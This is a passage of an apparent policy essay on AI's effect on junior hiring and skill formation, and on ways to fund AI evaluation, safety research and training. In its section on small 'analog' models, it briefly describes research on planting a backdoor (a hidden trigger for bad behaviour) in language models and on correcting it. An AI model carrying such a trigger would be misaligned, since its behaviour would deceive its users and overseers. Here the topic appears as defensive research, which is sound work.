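A November 2026 report on white-collar workers as a whole is consistent with the payroll data. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report lists AI as a possible cause.

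### Interest rates and earlier over-hiring

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make companies cautious about expanding, and technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Both factors could have reduced hiring in the jobs that AI affects.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their 2025 estimate allows for shocks that hit a whole firm, so it depends largely on comparing different kinds of workers at the same employer. If expensive credit made a bank cut all its hiring equally, the bank would not add to the gap between them. The result also held when they left out technology firms, where over-hiring was most obvious, and jobs that people can do from home. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that interest rates affect total employment but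 don't think they explain why entry-level workers suffered more.

These checks make the rival explanations less likely but do not rule them out. A firm short of money may well cut beginners first, because a new programmer costs more than she produces for a year or two. It may also cut more beginners in software than in accounting, and controlling for firm-wide shocks would not remove that difference.

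Over-hiring alone is a poor explanation for the Burning Glass figure. If companies had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, employment should have fallen back to its earlier trend, not 1.5 million below it. But that trend comes from a decade of very low interest rates, so it may be too high for today's rates. AI is unlikely to have caused the first part of the decline, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few companies had reorganised their work around it. It is a more plausible cause of the recent part.

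Even a fall in junior hiring caused entirely by AI would take years to shrink a profession. Suppose a profession has 50,000 experts, and each year 2,000 retire and 2,000 beginners become experts. If the number of beginners fell by 19%, eventually only 1,620 new experts would replace the 2,000 who retire each year. The profession would then lose 380 experts a year, or about 8% of its experts in a decade. Today's payroll data can therefore provide an early warning, but they can't show that a shortage of experts exists.

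Job counts also don't measure changes in what beginners learn after they are hired. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior programmers. In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors had started asking AI instead of senior colleagues how to write a piece of code or which library to use. They still asked seniors about system design and business needs. Juniors may learn more if seniors use the time they save to teach these harder subjects, but if the two groups just talk less, juniors may miss things they used to learn from those conversations.

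### Questions that nobody else can read

The clearest measure of a shared stock of knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions and anyone can read the answers for free. Someone who asks a chatbot instead saves time but leaves no public answer for the next person with the same problem.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimated how much of Stack Overflow's decline was due to ChatGPT by comparing it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early version was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the comparison sites.

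The site seems to have lost more than beginners' questions that others had already answered many times. Experienced users cut their posts about as much as newcomers did. The quality of posts, as rated by other users, also did not rise, though it should have if mainly poor posts had disappeared.

The decline in questions on Stack Overflow has since become a near-collapse. The technology site DevClass reported in January 2026 that users had posted 3,862 questions in December, 78% fewer than a year earlier. AI did not cause all of the decline. Stack Overflow had passed its peak years before ChatGPT, and many users complained that its moderators were unfriendly. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* that programming groups on Reddit, where people also go to talk to each other, did not decline in the same way.

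Wikipedia has held up better. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) studied twelve language editions and found no fall in visits or edits after ChatGPT's release, though visits grew more slowly in languages whose speakers had access to ChatGPT than in the others. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) looked at individual articles and found that editing and reading fell more for new, popular articles that covered what ChatGPT could already explain. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that visits by people had fallen by about 8% in a year, and blamed AI and social media. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, since editors usually start as readers.

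One reason for the difference may be that people edit Wikipedia to improve it but post on Stack Overflow mainly because they are stuck. AI removes the need to ask for help more completely than it removes the desire to improve an article.

Stack Overflow's decline fits Acemoglu and colleagues' prediction that AI advice would deplete shared knowledge, but it doesn't show that programmers know less in total. Many of the questions they would have posted there now go to chatbots. The AI companies can learn from those conversations, so some of the knowledge has moved from a public archive to private ones. Other programmers benefit from it only through the models those companies sell or give away.

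AI can also add to people's shared knowledge. *Cognitive Debt*, a critical review of AI's effects on thinking, cites the philosopher Andy Clark's example of Go. After AI systems began to beat the best players, people tried more new moves and explored parts of the game they had long neglected.

AI use can harm people other than the user even when it doesn't shrink a shared stock of knowledge. FutureEd describes an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey, reported in a draft titled "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching". One of the researchers, Alp Sungu, thinks teachers may be using AI to produce lesson plans and homework with very little thought. If so, the teachers save time while their students get worse lessons. The schools employ the teachers and could lose fees, so they have a reason to stop this, whereas nobody has a similar reason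 to keep Stack Overflow's answers up to date.

### A test for a whole profession

There is good evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them. Experiments with schoolchildren, programmers and other adults support this, and the ALEKS records suggest that it also happens outside experiments. People often learn more when AI explains or gives hints, so the loss is not inevitable. The fall in young people's share of jobs exposed to AI is also well documented, but its cause is disputed. The claim that a whole profession is losing its ability to check AI still rests on theory, including Lovett's argument about the cognitive commons. The case of Stack Overflow shows that individual choices can deplete a shared resource, but it is evidence about an archive of answers rather than a profession's judgement.

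No study yet measures a profession's total capacity to check AI output. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), this is because experiments can show what people learn, but only for small groups, while AI companies' records cover millions of users but show only what they did with AI, not what they could do without it.

Auditors' ability to catch AI errors could be measured directly. Each year, testers could give a random sample of auditors from many firms a set of AI-written accounts with known errors, and count how many errors each auditor found unaided. Suppose the number of auditors fell from 40,000 to 38,000, and the share of errors an average auditor found fell from 75% to 60%. If each auditor had one error to find, the profession would catch 30,000 errors at first and 22,800 later. Its capacity to catch errors would have fallen by 24%, although the number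 of auditors would have fallen by only 5%.

To find out whether AI was the cause, researchers would need to compare firms that adopted it at different times. Ideally, some firms would choose at random which trainees got it first. Researchers would also need to follow the trainees for at least five years, including those who left the profession. If trainees who learned with AI found as many errors as the others, the main argument for protecting traditional junior work would fail.

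Records of where trained people later worked would show whether, when a firm trains too few people, the loss falls mainly on that firm or on other employers and their clients. An audit firm could give the error-finding test to its own staff, but it would have little reason to pay for testing staff at other firms.

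## Ways of organising and paying for the three resources

A yearly test of auditors' unaided skill would need people to write it, pay for it and keep it running. A government could do all of this itself. It could also give grants, offer prizes, charge the companies that create the need for it, or help users share the cost.

### Public institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful AI models before their release. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to leading models, according to *The Alignment Project*, the institute's page about one of its grant funds. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the promise to growing concern about security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

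A public institute is well suited to tests that draw on secret knowledge, since the state already employs people who know what makes a pathogen or hacking code dangerous. It can also share its results for free. But it depends on politicians for its budget and, like private evaluators, often depends on developers for access to their models.

The American counterpart has declined without closing. It has had three names since 2023, most recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. In April 2026 one director lasted only days, and the next resigned after a few months. By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its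 staff had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. Critics fear the center will soften its findings to please the industry, while others hope closeness to the president will bring it more money.

Officials can use unpublished results to guide their decisions, but a hospital choosing an AI system has no access to them. Americans can read what the British institute publishes about American models. Britain spends about $80 million a year on the institute, according to the Associated Press, so British taxpayers pay much of the cost of checking an industry based mainly in the United States.

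In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to put the American center into law, which would make the center harder for a president to abolish. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was not enough and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

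An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress still has to vote for the money each year. In November, the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described the 2027 science budgets as unsettled, with temporary funding due to run out on December 11. A law could also require the center to publish its results, which would help outside users more than a larger budget for secret tests.

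### The Alignment Project

Funders can pool money for research grants. The UK AI Security Institute tried this with the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each. Amazon offered up to £5 million of cloud computing, and private investors were ready to back ideas that could become businesses. The first funders also included Anthropic, British and Canadian public bodies, and several philanthropists.

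By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that £5.6 million of that came from OpenAI, with further support from Microsoft and others. The fund chose 60 projects in eight countries from over 800 applications, about one in thirteen, and the average grant was about £450,000. If even a quarter of the rejected applications were good enough to fund, funding them at that average would have cost about £83 million more.

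Joint funding has advantages for companies as well as for the state. OpenAI could pay for outside research without setting up its own selection process, and a researcher who wants to criticise OpenAI may prefer a grant from a public body. The early public money may also have encouraged others to join. But nobody can tell from the total how much of the £12 million increase was additional, because a company that gives £5.6 million to a public fund may give that much less to universities directly.

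Google and Meta were not among the funders, though both can use whatever the researchers publish. The fund also depended heavily on OpenAI, whose contribution was enough for about twelve average grants. Most of its advisers were academics, but one, Zico Kolter, had joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties don't show that OpenAI influenced any grant, but a fund that takes company money should publish its rules on conflicts of interest and accept contributions before it chooses projects, so that no company can withdraw support from a project it dislikes.

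Continuity was a bigger problem. In February the government announced that a second round would open in the summer. By August, applications had closed and, according to the project's website, a similar programme in 2026 was "unlikely", though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Two months later the government promised the institute £120 million, so a general shortage of public money probably does not explain the change. The coalition of companies and philanthropists did not guarantee a second round either.

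A researcher who had spent the spring preparing an application lost a few months' work. The larger problem is that a university can't hire a lecturer or admit doctoral students to a field on the basis of one round of grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a separate £5 million fund that the institute has also run, with grants of up to £200,000. Several short programmes can support the same number of projects as a long one, but they give newcomers less reason to build a career in the field. The Alignment Project could have split its £27 million into three yearly rounds of £9 million. That would have started fewer projects in the first year, but rejected applicants could have improved their proposals and tried again.

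### Prizes and publicly set challenges

Unlike a grant, which pays for effort, a prize pays only for success. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. The offer attracted John Harrison, a self-taught clockmaker, at a time when many astronomers expected the answer to come from observing the stars. Harrison spent decades on the problem and then had to fight for the money.

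A prize suits safety research when judges can verify the result. For example, they could plant a hidden flaw in a model and reward the first team to find it. They would find it harder to verify that a method would keep a future, more capable model honest. Prizes also favour teams that can afford to work unpaid, and several teams may pay for the same failed experiment. Britain's October package included a £15 million prize, but Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes it as a prize for AI solutions to public policy problems, starting with healthcare.

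A government can also pay people to build AI benchmarks. *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a small federal office to commission benchmarks on matters of national importance. About ten managers would spend up to three months choosing five problems with the help of other agencies and outside experts. They would then pay universities, companies or non-profits to build the tests, and post the scores on a public leaderboard. The office would also accept unsolicited proposals and support good tests that already exist.

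The proposed one-year pilot would cost $50 million, half of it for five tests at $5 million each and half for staff, workshops and expert advice. IFP compares this with a benchmark of office tasks that took 3,000 hours to build, at a labour cost of nearly $1 million, or more than $300 an hour. By that comparison, $5 million per test may be generous.

IFP argues that companies favour tests of what they can sell, while academics favour specialised tasks they can publish. A public office could commission tests that neither group would build, such as a test of whether AI can predict which drugs will fail in clinical trials. The office would consider its pilot successful if leading developers adopted the tests and research on them advanced. But developers are most likely to adopt tests of things they already want to improve, so an office that relied on adoption to show success might also end up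 favouring commercial problems.

IFP also observes that AI systems improve at whatever a popular benchmark measures. That improvement is the purpose of a benchmark on drug trials, but a public leaderboard for hacking could help developers build more dangerous systems. A government would therefore do better to give hacking tests to an institute that can keep the questions secret.

A one-year pilot would also not settle who keeps the tests useful after developers have trained on them. ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter* recommends a permanent government office to maintain a collection of benchmarks in partnership with outside organisations. The foundation makes benchmarks and could benefit from such partnerships, but maintaining benchmarks does require a longer commitment than creating them.

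When a government knows what product it wants, it can promise to buy it. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand production. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) suggests similar commitments for AI security where the technical goal is clear, such as protecting the large computer clusters that train models. For earlier-stage research, it recommends small, fast grants, and cites an older American programme of this kind in which more than 10% of projects led to "transformative research results".

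### Computing credits, model access and small research models

Companies can contribute things other than money. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British laboratory with up to £300 million of "government funding and company commitments". The government is providing £100 million, and Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million of credits and model access.

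Credits are worth less to the laboratory than the same amount of cash. It can't use them to pay a microbiologist's salary, for example. Suppose the companies donate £200 million of credits, and running the models costs them 40% of the normal price, or £80 million. If the laboratory would have spent only £50 million of its own money on model use, the credits save it £50 million, and the rest are worth less to it than their listed price. Credits also make it easier for the laboratory to use the donors' models than a competitor's, even where the competitor's would suit the work better.

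Access to unreleased models is different because money often can't buy it. Kraprayoon proposes a consortium, led by two American research agencies, in which companies would supply models and computing credits. In return, they would get publicly funded researchers working on their problems, early use of the findings and full commercial rights. These terms would attract companies but could turn public research into product development. The consortium could reduce this risk by requiring publication and letting the agencies choose the research questions.

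Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any developer that releases a leading model to also release a small "analog", trained on the same data and then taught to imitate the larger model. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as the larger model. Within three months of the main release, anyone could download the analog and study its inner workings. Regulators could fine a developer that refused, or suspend its future releases.

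The plan relies on safety methods developed on a small model also working on the larger model it stands for. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, researchers used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to find a correction for a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. When they transferred the correction to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to below 5%. In another experiment, methods carried over from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. These results support the idea, but the larger models were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones. The proposed analogs would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the models they stood for, and the experiments don't show that the methods would transfer across that difference in size.

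Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at an AI company called Martian, estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost about $93,000. This is probably far too low, because they assume 5,700 hours of processor time for basic training, while Meta reported using about 1.46 million hours for a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. At the hourly price they use, that would cost about $18 million. The largest developers could afford this, but the rule would be a real expense for smaller ones. Some analogs might also be too dangerous to release, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

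Governments can provide computing power themselves. The National AI Research Resource, an American pilot programme since 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and software. The House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would put it into law. Public computing lets a university run large experiments without asking a developer for credits, but it doesn't give the university access to a company's private models.

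### Levies on developers

A levy can provide regular money for ongoing work, such as testing each new model. Australian farmers pay industry research bodies a levy on what they sell, and the government matches the research spending up to 0.5% of the industry's output. The levy stops farmers from free riding on research that others pay for. But a levy lasts only while it has political support. In 2021, British growers of vegetables, fruit and potatoes voted to end their levies, and the government did so.

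If AI developers had combined annual sales of $100 billion, a 0.5% levy on those sales would raise $500 million a year, more than twice the highest estimate of what governments worldwide spent on AI safety in 2025. Whether developers should pay that much depends on the principle used to share the cost.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a smaller version for audits, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to developers and pay them from industry fees. The Federation prefers this to testing by the government alone, partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent.

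Developers could choose whether to join, so careful ones might pay to prove themselves while careless ones stayed out to avoid the fee and the audit. The government could encourage developers to join by buying AI only from members, although this would have little effect on companies that sell nothing to the state.

A regulator funded by fees may also come to treat the companies that pay as customers. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration to review new medicines, and the agency has agreed to deadlines in return. The fees paid for more reviewers, and reviews became faster. But Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency disputed their data. An AI levy would be safer if the law fixed the rate and developers had no part in setting the testers'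 deadlines.

### Assurance contracts and quadratic funding

Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use assurance contracts, which take backers' money only if a project reaches its funding target. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a stronger version, the dominant assurance contract, which also pays backers if the project misses its target.

Suppose a test of medical AI costs $2 million and is worth $300,000 to each of ten hospitals. An organiser asks each hospital to sign a contract to pay $220,000. If all ten sign, the organiser builds the test and keeps the remaining $200,000. If any hospital refuses, nobody pays for the test, and the organiser gives $10,000 to each hospital that signed.

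| What the other nine do | Hospital signs | Hospital refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All sign | gains $80,000 | gains nothing |
| At least one refuses | gains $10,000 | gains nothing |

Signing is better in both cases, so no hospital has to guess what the others will do. In laboratory experiments, Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas found that such refund bonuses made groups more likely to fund a shared good. The organiser still has to know roughly what the test is worth to each hospital. A hospital that valued the test at only $150,000 would lose by signing if the other nine signed. These contracts therefore suit a test with a few known users.

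Quadratic funding suits goods with many small users. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018. People give what they like to projects, and a government or philanthropist adds money so that each project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here F is the project's total funding and each c is one contributor's gift. The formula gives larger subsidies to projects that many people support. If a hundred researchers give $10 each to an open safety tool, their gifts come to $1,000 and the tool receives $100,000. If one company gives $1,000 to a different tool, that tool receives $1,000 and no subsidy.

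It also corrects for free riding. Once each of the hundred has given $10, another dollar from any of them raises the total by about $100. A researcher will therefore give that dollar if each extra dollar of funding for the tool is worth at least one cent to them. If it is worth exactly one cent to each of the hundred, it is worth a dollar in total, which is where funding should stop under Samuelson's condition.

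Gitcoin, a fund for open-source software, has used the method since 2019. The method's main weakness is fraud. The company could split its $1,000 among a hundred fake names and collect the $99,000 subsidy, so organisers have to check that donors are real and independent. The funder also needs enough money to pay the full subsidy. If the funder in this example had only $33,000 for the researchers' tool, an extra donated dollar would add about $34 instead of $100, and people would give less than the ideal amount. The method also can't draw attention to a danger that few donors understand, so it suits software tools and public archives of answers better than research on rare catastrophes.

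### Training levies, apprenticeships and junior posts

Public money can maintain a profession's skill only if it changes what employers do. Denmark addresses the poaching of trained workers directly by requiring every employer, including those that train nobody, to pay into a national fund for each employee. The fund reimburses employers for apprentices' wages during their weeks at school.

Suppose two audit firms each have a payroll of $100 million and pay a levy of 0.05%, or $50,000. One trains forty juniors and the other trains none. The first receives the combined $100,000, or $2,500 per trainee. In the earlier example of the analyst, the employer and trainee expected to gain $1,000 less than the training cost, so this grant would be enough to change their decision. A much larger grant would mostly pay for training that would have happened anyway.

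England's experience suggests that a levy that lets employers choose the trainees may raise training budgets without bringing in beginners. Since 2017, large employers there have paid 0.5% of their payroll above £3 million, and can reclaim the money only for apprenticeship training. The number of people starting apprenticeships fell from about 495,000 in the year to July 2017 to about 376,000 the following year. Employers also shifted toward higher-level courses, often for staff they already had, including managers taking master's degrees. In January 2026 the government stopped paying for new master's-level apprenticeships for most people over 21.

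In 2020 France introduced a bonus of up to €8,000 for employers who took on an apprentice. New contracts rose from about 370,000 in 2019 to more than 800,000 in 2022, though changes to the apprenticeship rules in 2018 also contributed. Most of the growth was among students in higher education, many of whom would probably have studied and found work without the bonus. The economist Bruno Coquet argued in 2023 that much of the money was a windfall for employers. The French programme shows that a large subsidy can create junior places quickly, which is useful in an emergency, but that each additional trainee is expensive.

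In a 2007 study of Swiss firms, Samuel Mühlemann and colleagues found that the net cost of training affected whether a firm took apprentices, but not how many it took once it had decided to train. Subsidies for firms that don't yet train should therefore create more apprenticeships than subsidies for firms that already do.

AI could increase the subsidy that firms need to train apprentices. Swiss employers on average recover the cost of training through the work apprentices do during it. German employers more often lose money at first and benefit later by keeping the people they trained. If AI takes over the simple paid work, apprentices in both countries will bring in less during training, and firms that used to train at a profit may stop taking them on.

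Governments can also pay for junior posts directly, as Medicare does in American hospitals. In 1997 Congress capped the number of posts Medicare would support, yet hospitals later created many more without that support. Amitabh Chandra, Dhruv Khullar and Gail Wilensky argued in 2014 that trainee doctors largely pay for their own training by accepting low wages. Where that is true, a public salary may replace private money. Public funding should add more posts in a field where trainees bring in little revenue, such as testing AI for catastrophic risks. Kraprayoon proposes a fellowship of about $40 million a year for doctoral students and other young researchers in AI security. Some would work in government laboratories, and others would spend a fixed term choosing small grants, which would also train future grant managers.

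None of these schemes guarantees that trainees learn to work without AI. An employer could collect a grant for a junior who spends three years only approving AI output. A fund could hold back part of each payment until the trainee passes an unaided test, such as finding errors in AI-written accounts. It would also need to check who supervises the trainees, since Ide's model suggests that training places with the best experts matter more than the total number of places.

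### What rival countries can share

Governments that compete over AI can still pay for some work together. In May 2026 more than 100 participants from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei were among those who contributed to the resulting report, the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The report identifies "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing and an accident anywhere could hurt everyone. It compares this to how Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information.

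Bengio and colleagues give several examples:

- **Risk thresholds:** Countries can agree how much help with a cyberattack is too much for a model to give, without revealing how they build their own models.
- **Evaluations of risk:** Testers can share methods and results. They should be more careful with questions about weapons, which could teach an attacker something.
- **Risk-management standards:** Companies can follow the same procedure for deciding when a model is safe to release and still compete on what it does.
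- **Verification:** Special features in computer chips could let a country prove that it is keeping a promise without exposing trade secrets.

The consensus has no budget, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as a scientific document rather than a policy. People who attend a conference on cooperation are also likely to favour it. But Chinese and American laboratories would give up much less by agreeing on a threshold than by sharing a new training method. Research that is closer to improving AI capabilities is easier to pool among allies, as the Alignment Project did with Canadian and Australian public bodies.

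Members of a joint programme also have to decide who contributes what. The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, include the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, and they contribute mostly parts instead of money. This lets each government spend at home and learn how to build the parts. It has also made the project hard to manage, and research that members once expected to begin in the 2010s is now due to start in 2034. AI develops too quickly for such delays. A shared collection of incident reports or a common testing method would be a better first project, because one country could start it cheaply and others could add to it later.

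### Matching the instruments to the resources

| Instrument | Evaluation | Safety research | Human skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute | Suits secret or dangerous tests | Suits work on unreleased models | Can train evaluators on the job |
| Pooled grants | Suit new tests, but often leave upkeep unpaid | Suit open questions, if rounds continue | Suit doctorates and fellowships |
| Prizes and set challenges | Suit neglected subjects | Suit problems with a checkable answer | Poor fit |
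| Credits and model access | Provide access that money may not buy | Pay for computing, not for people | Poor fit |
| Required small models | Give outsiders a stand-in to test | Suit study of how models work | Useful for teaching |
| Developer levy | Suits repeated tests and audits | Suits long programmes, if others choose the projects | Could fund a reserve of experts |
| Assurance contract | Suits a test with a few known users | Poor fit for catastrophic risks | Could fund a shared training course |
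| Quadratic funding | Suits open tests with many users | Suits widely used tools | Suits public archives of answers |
| Training levy and trainee grants | Supply future testers | Supply future researchers | Suit professions where firms poach |
| International pooling | Suits thresholds, methods and results | Suits work with little capability spillover | Suits exchanges of staff |
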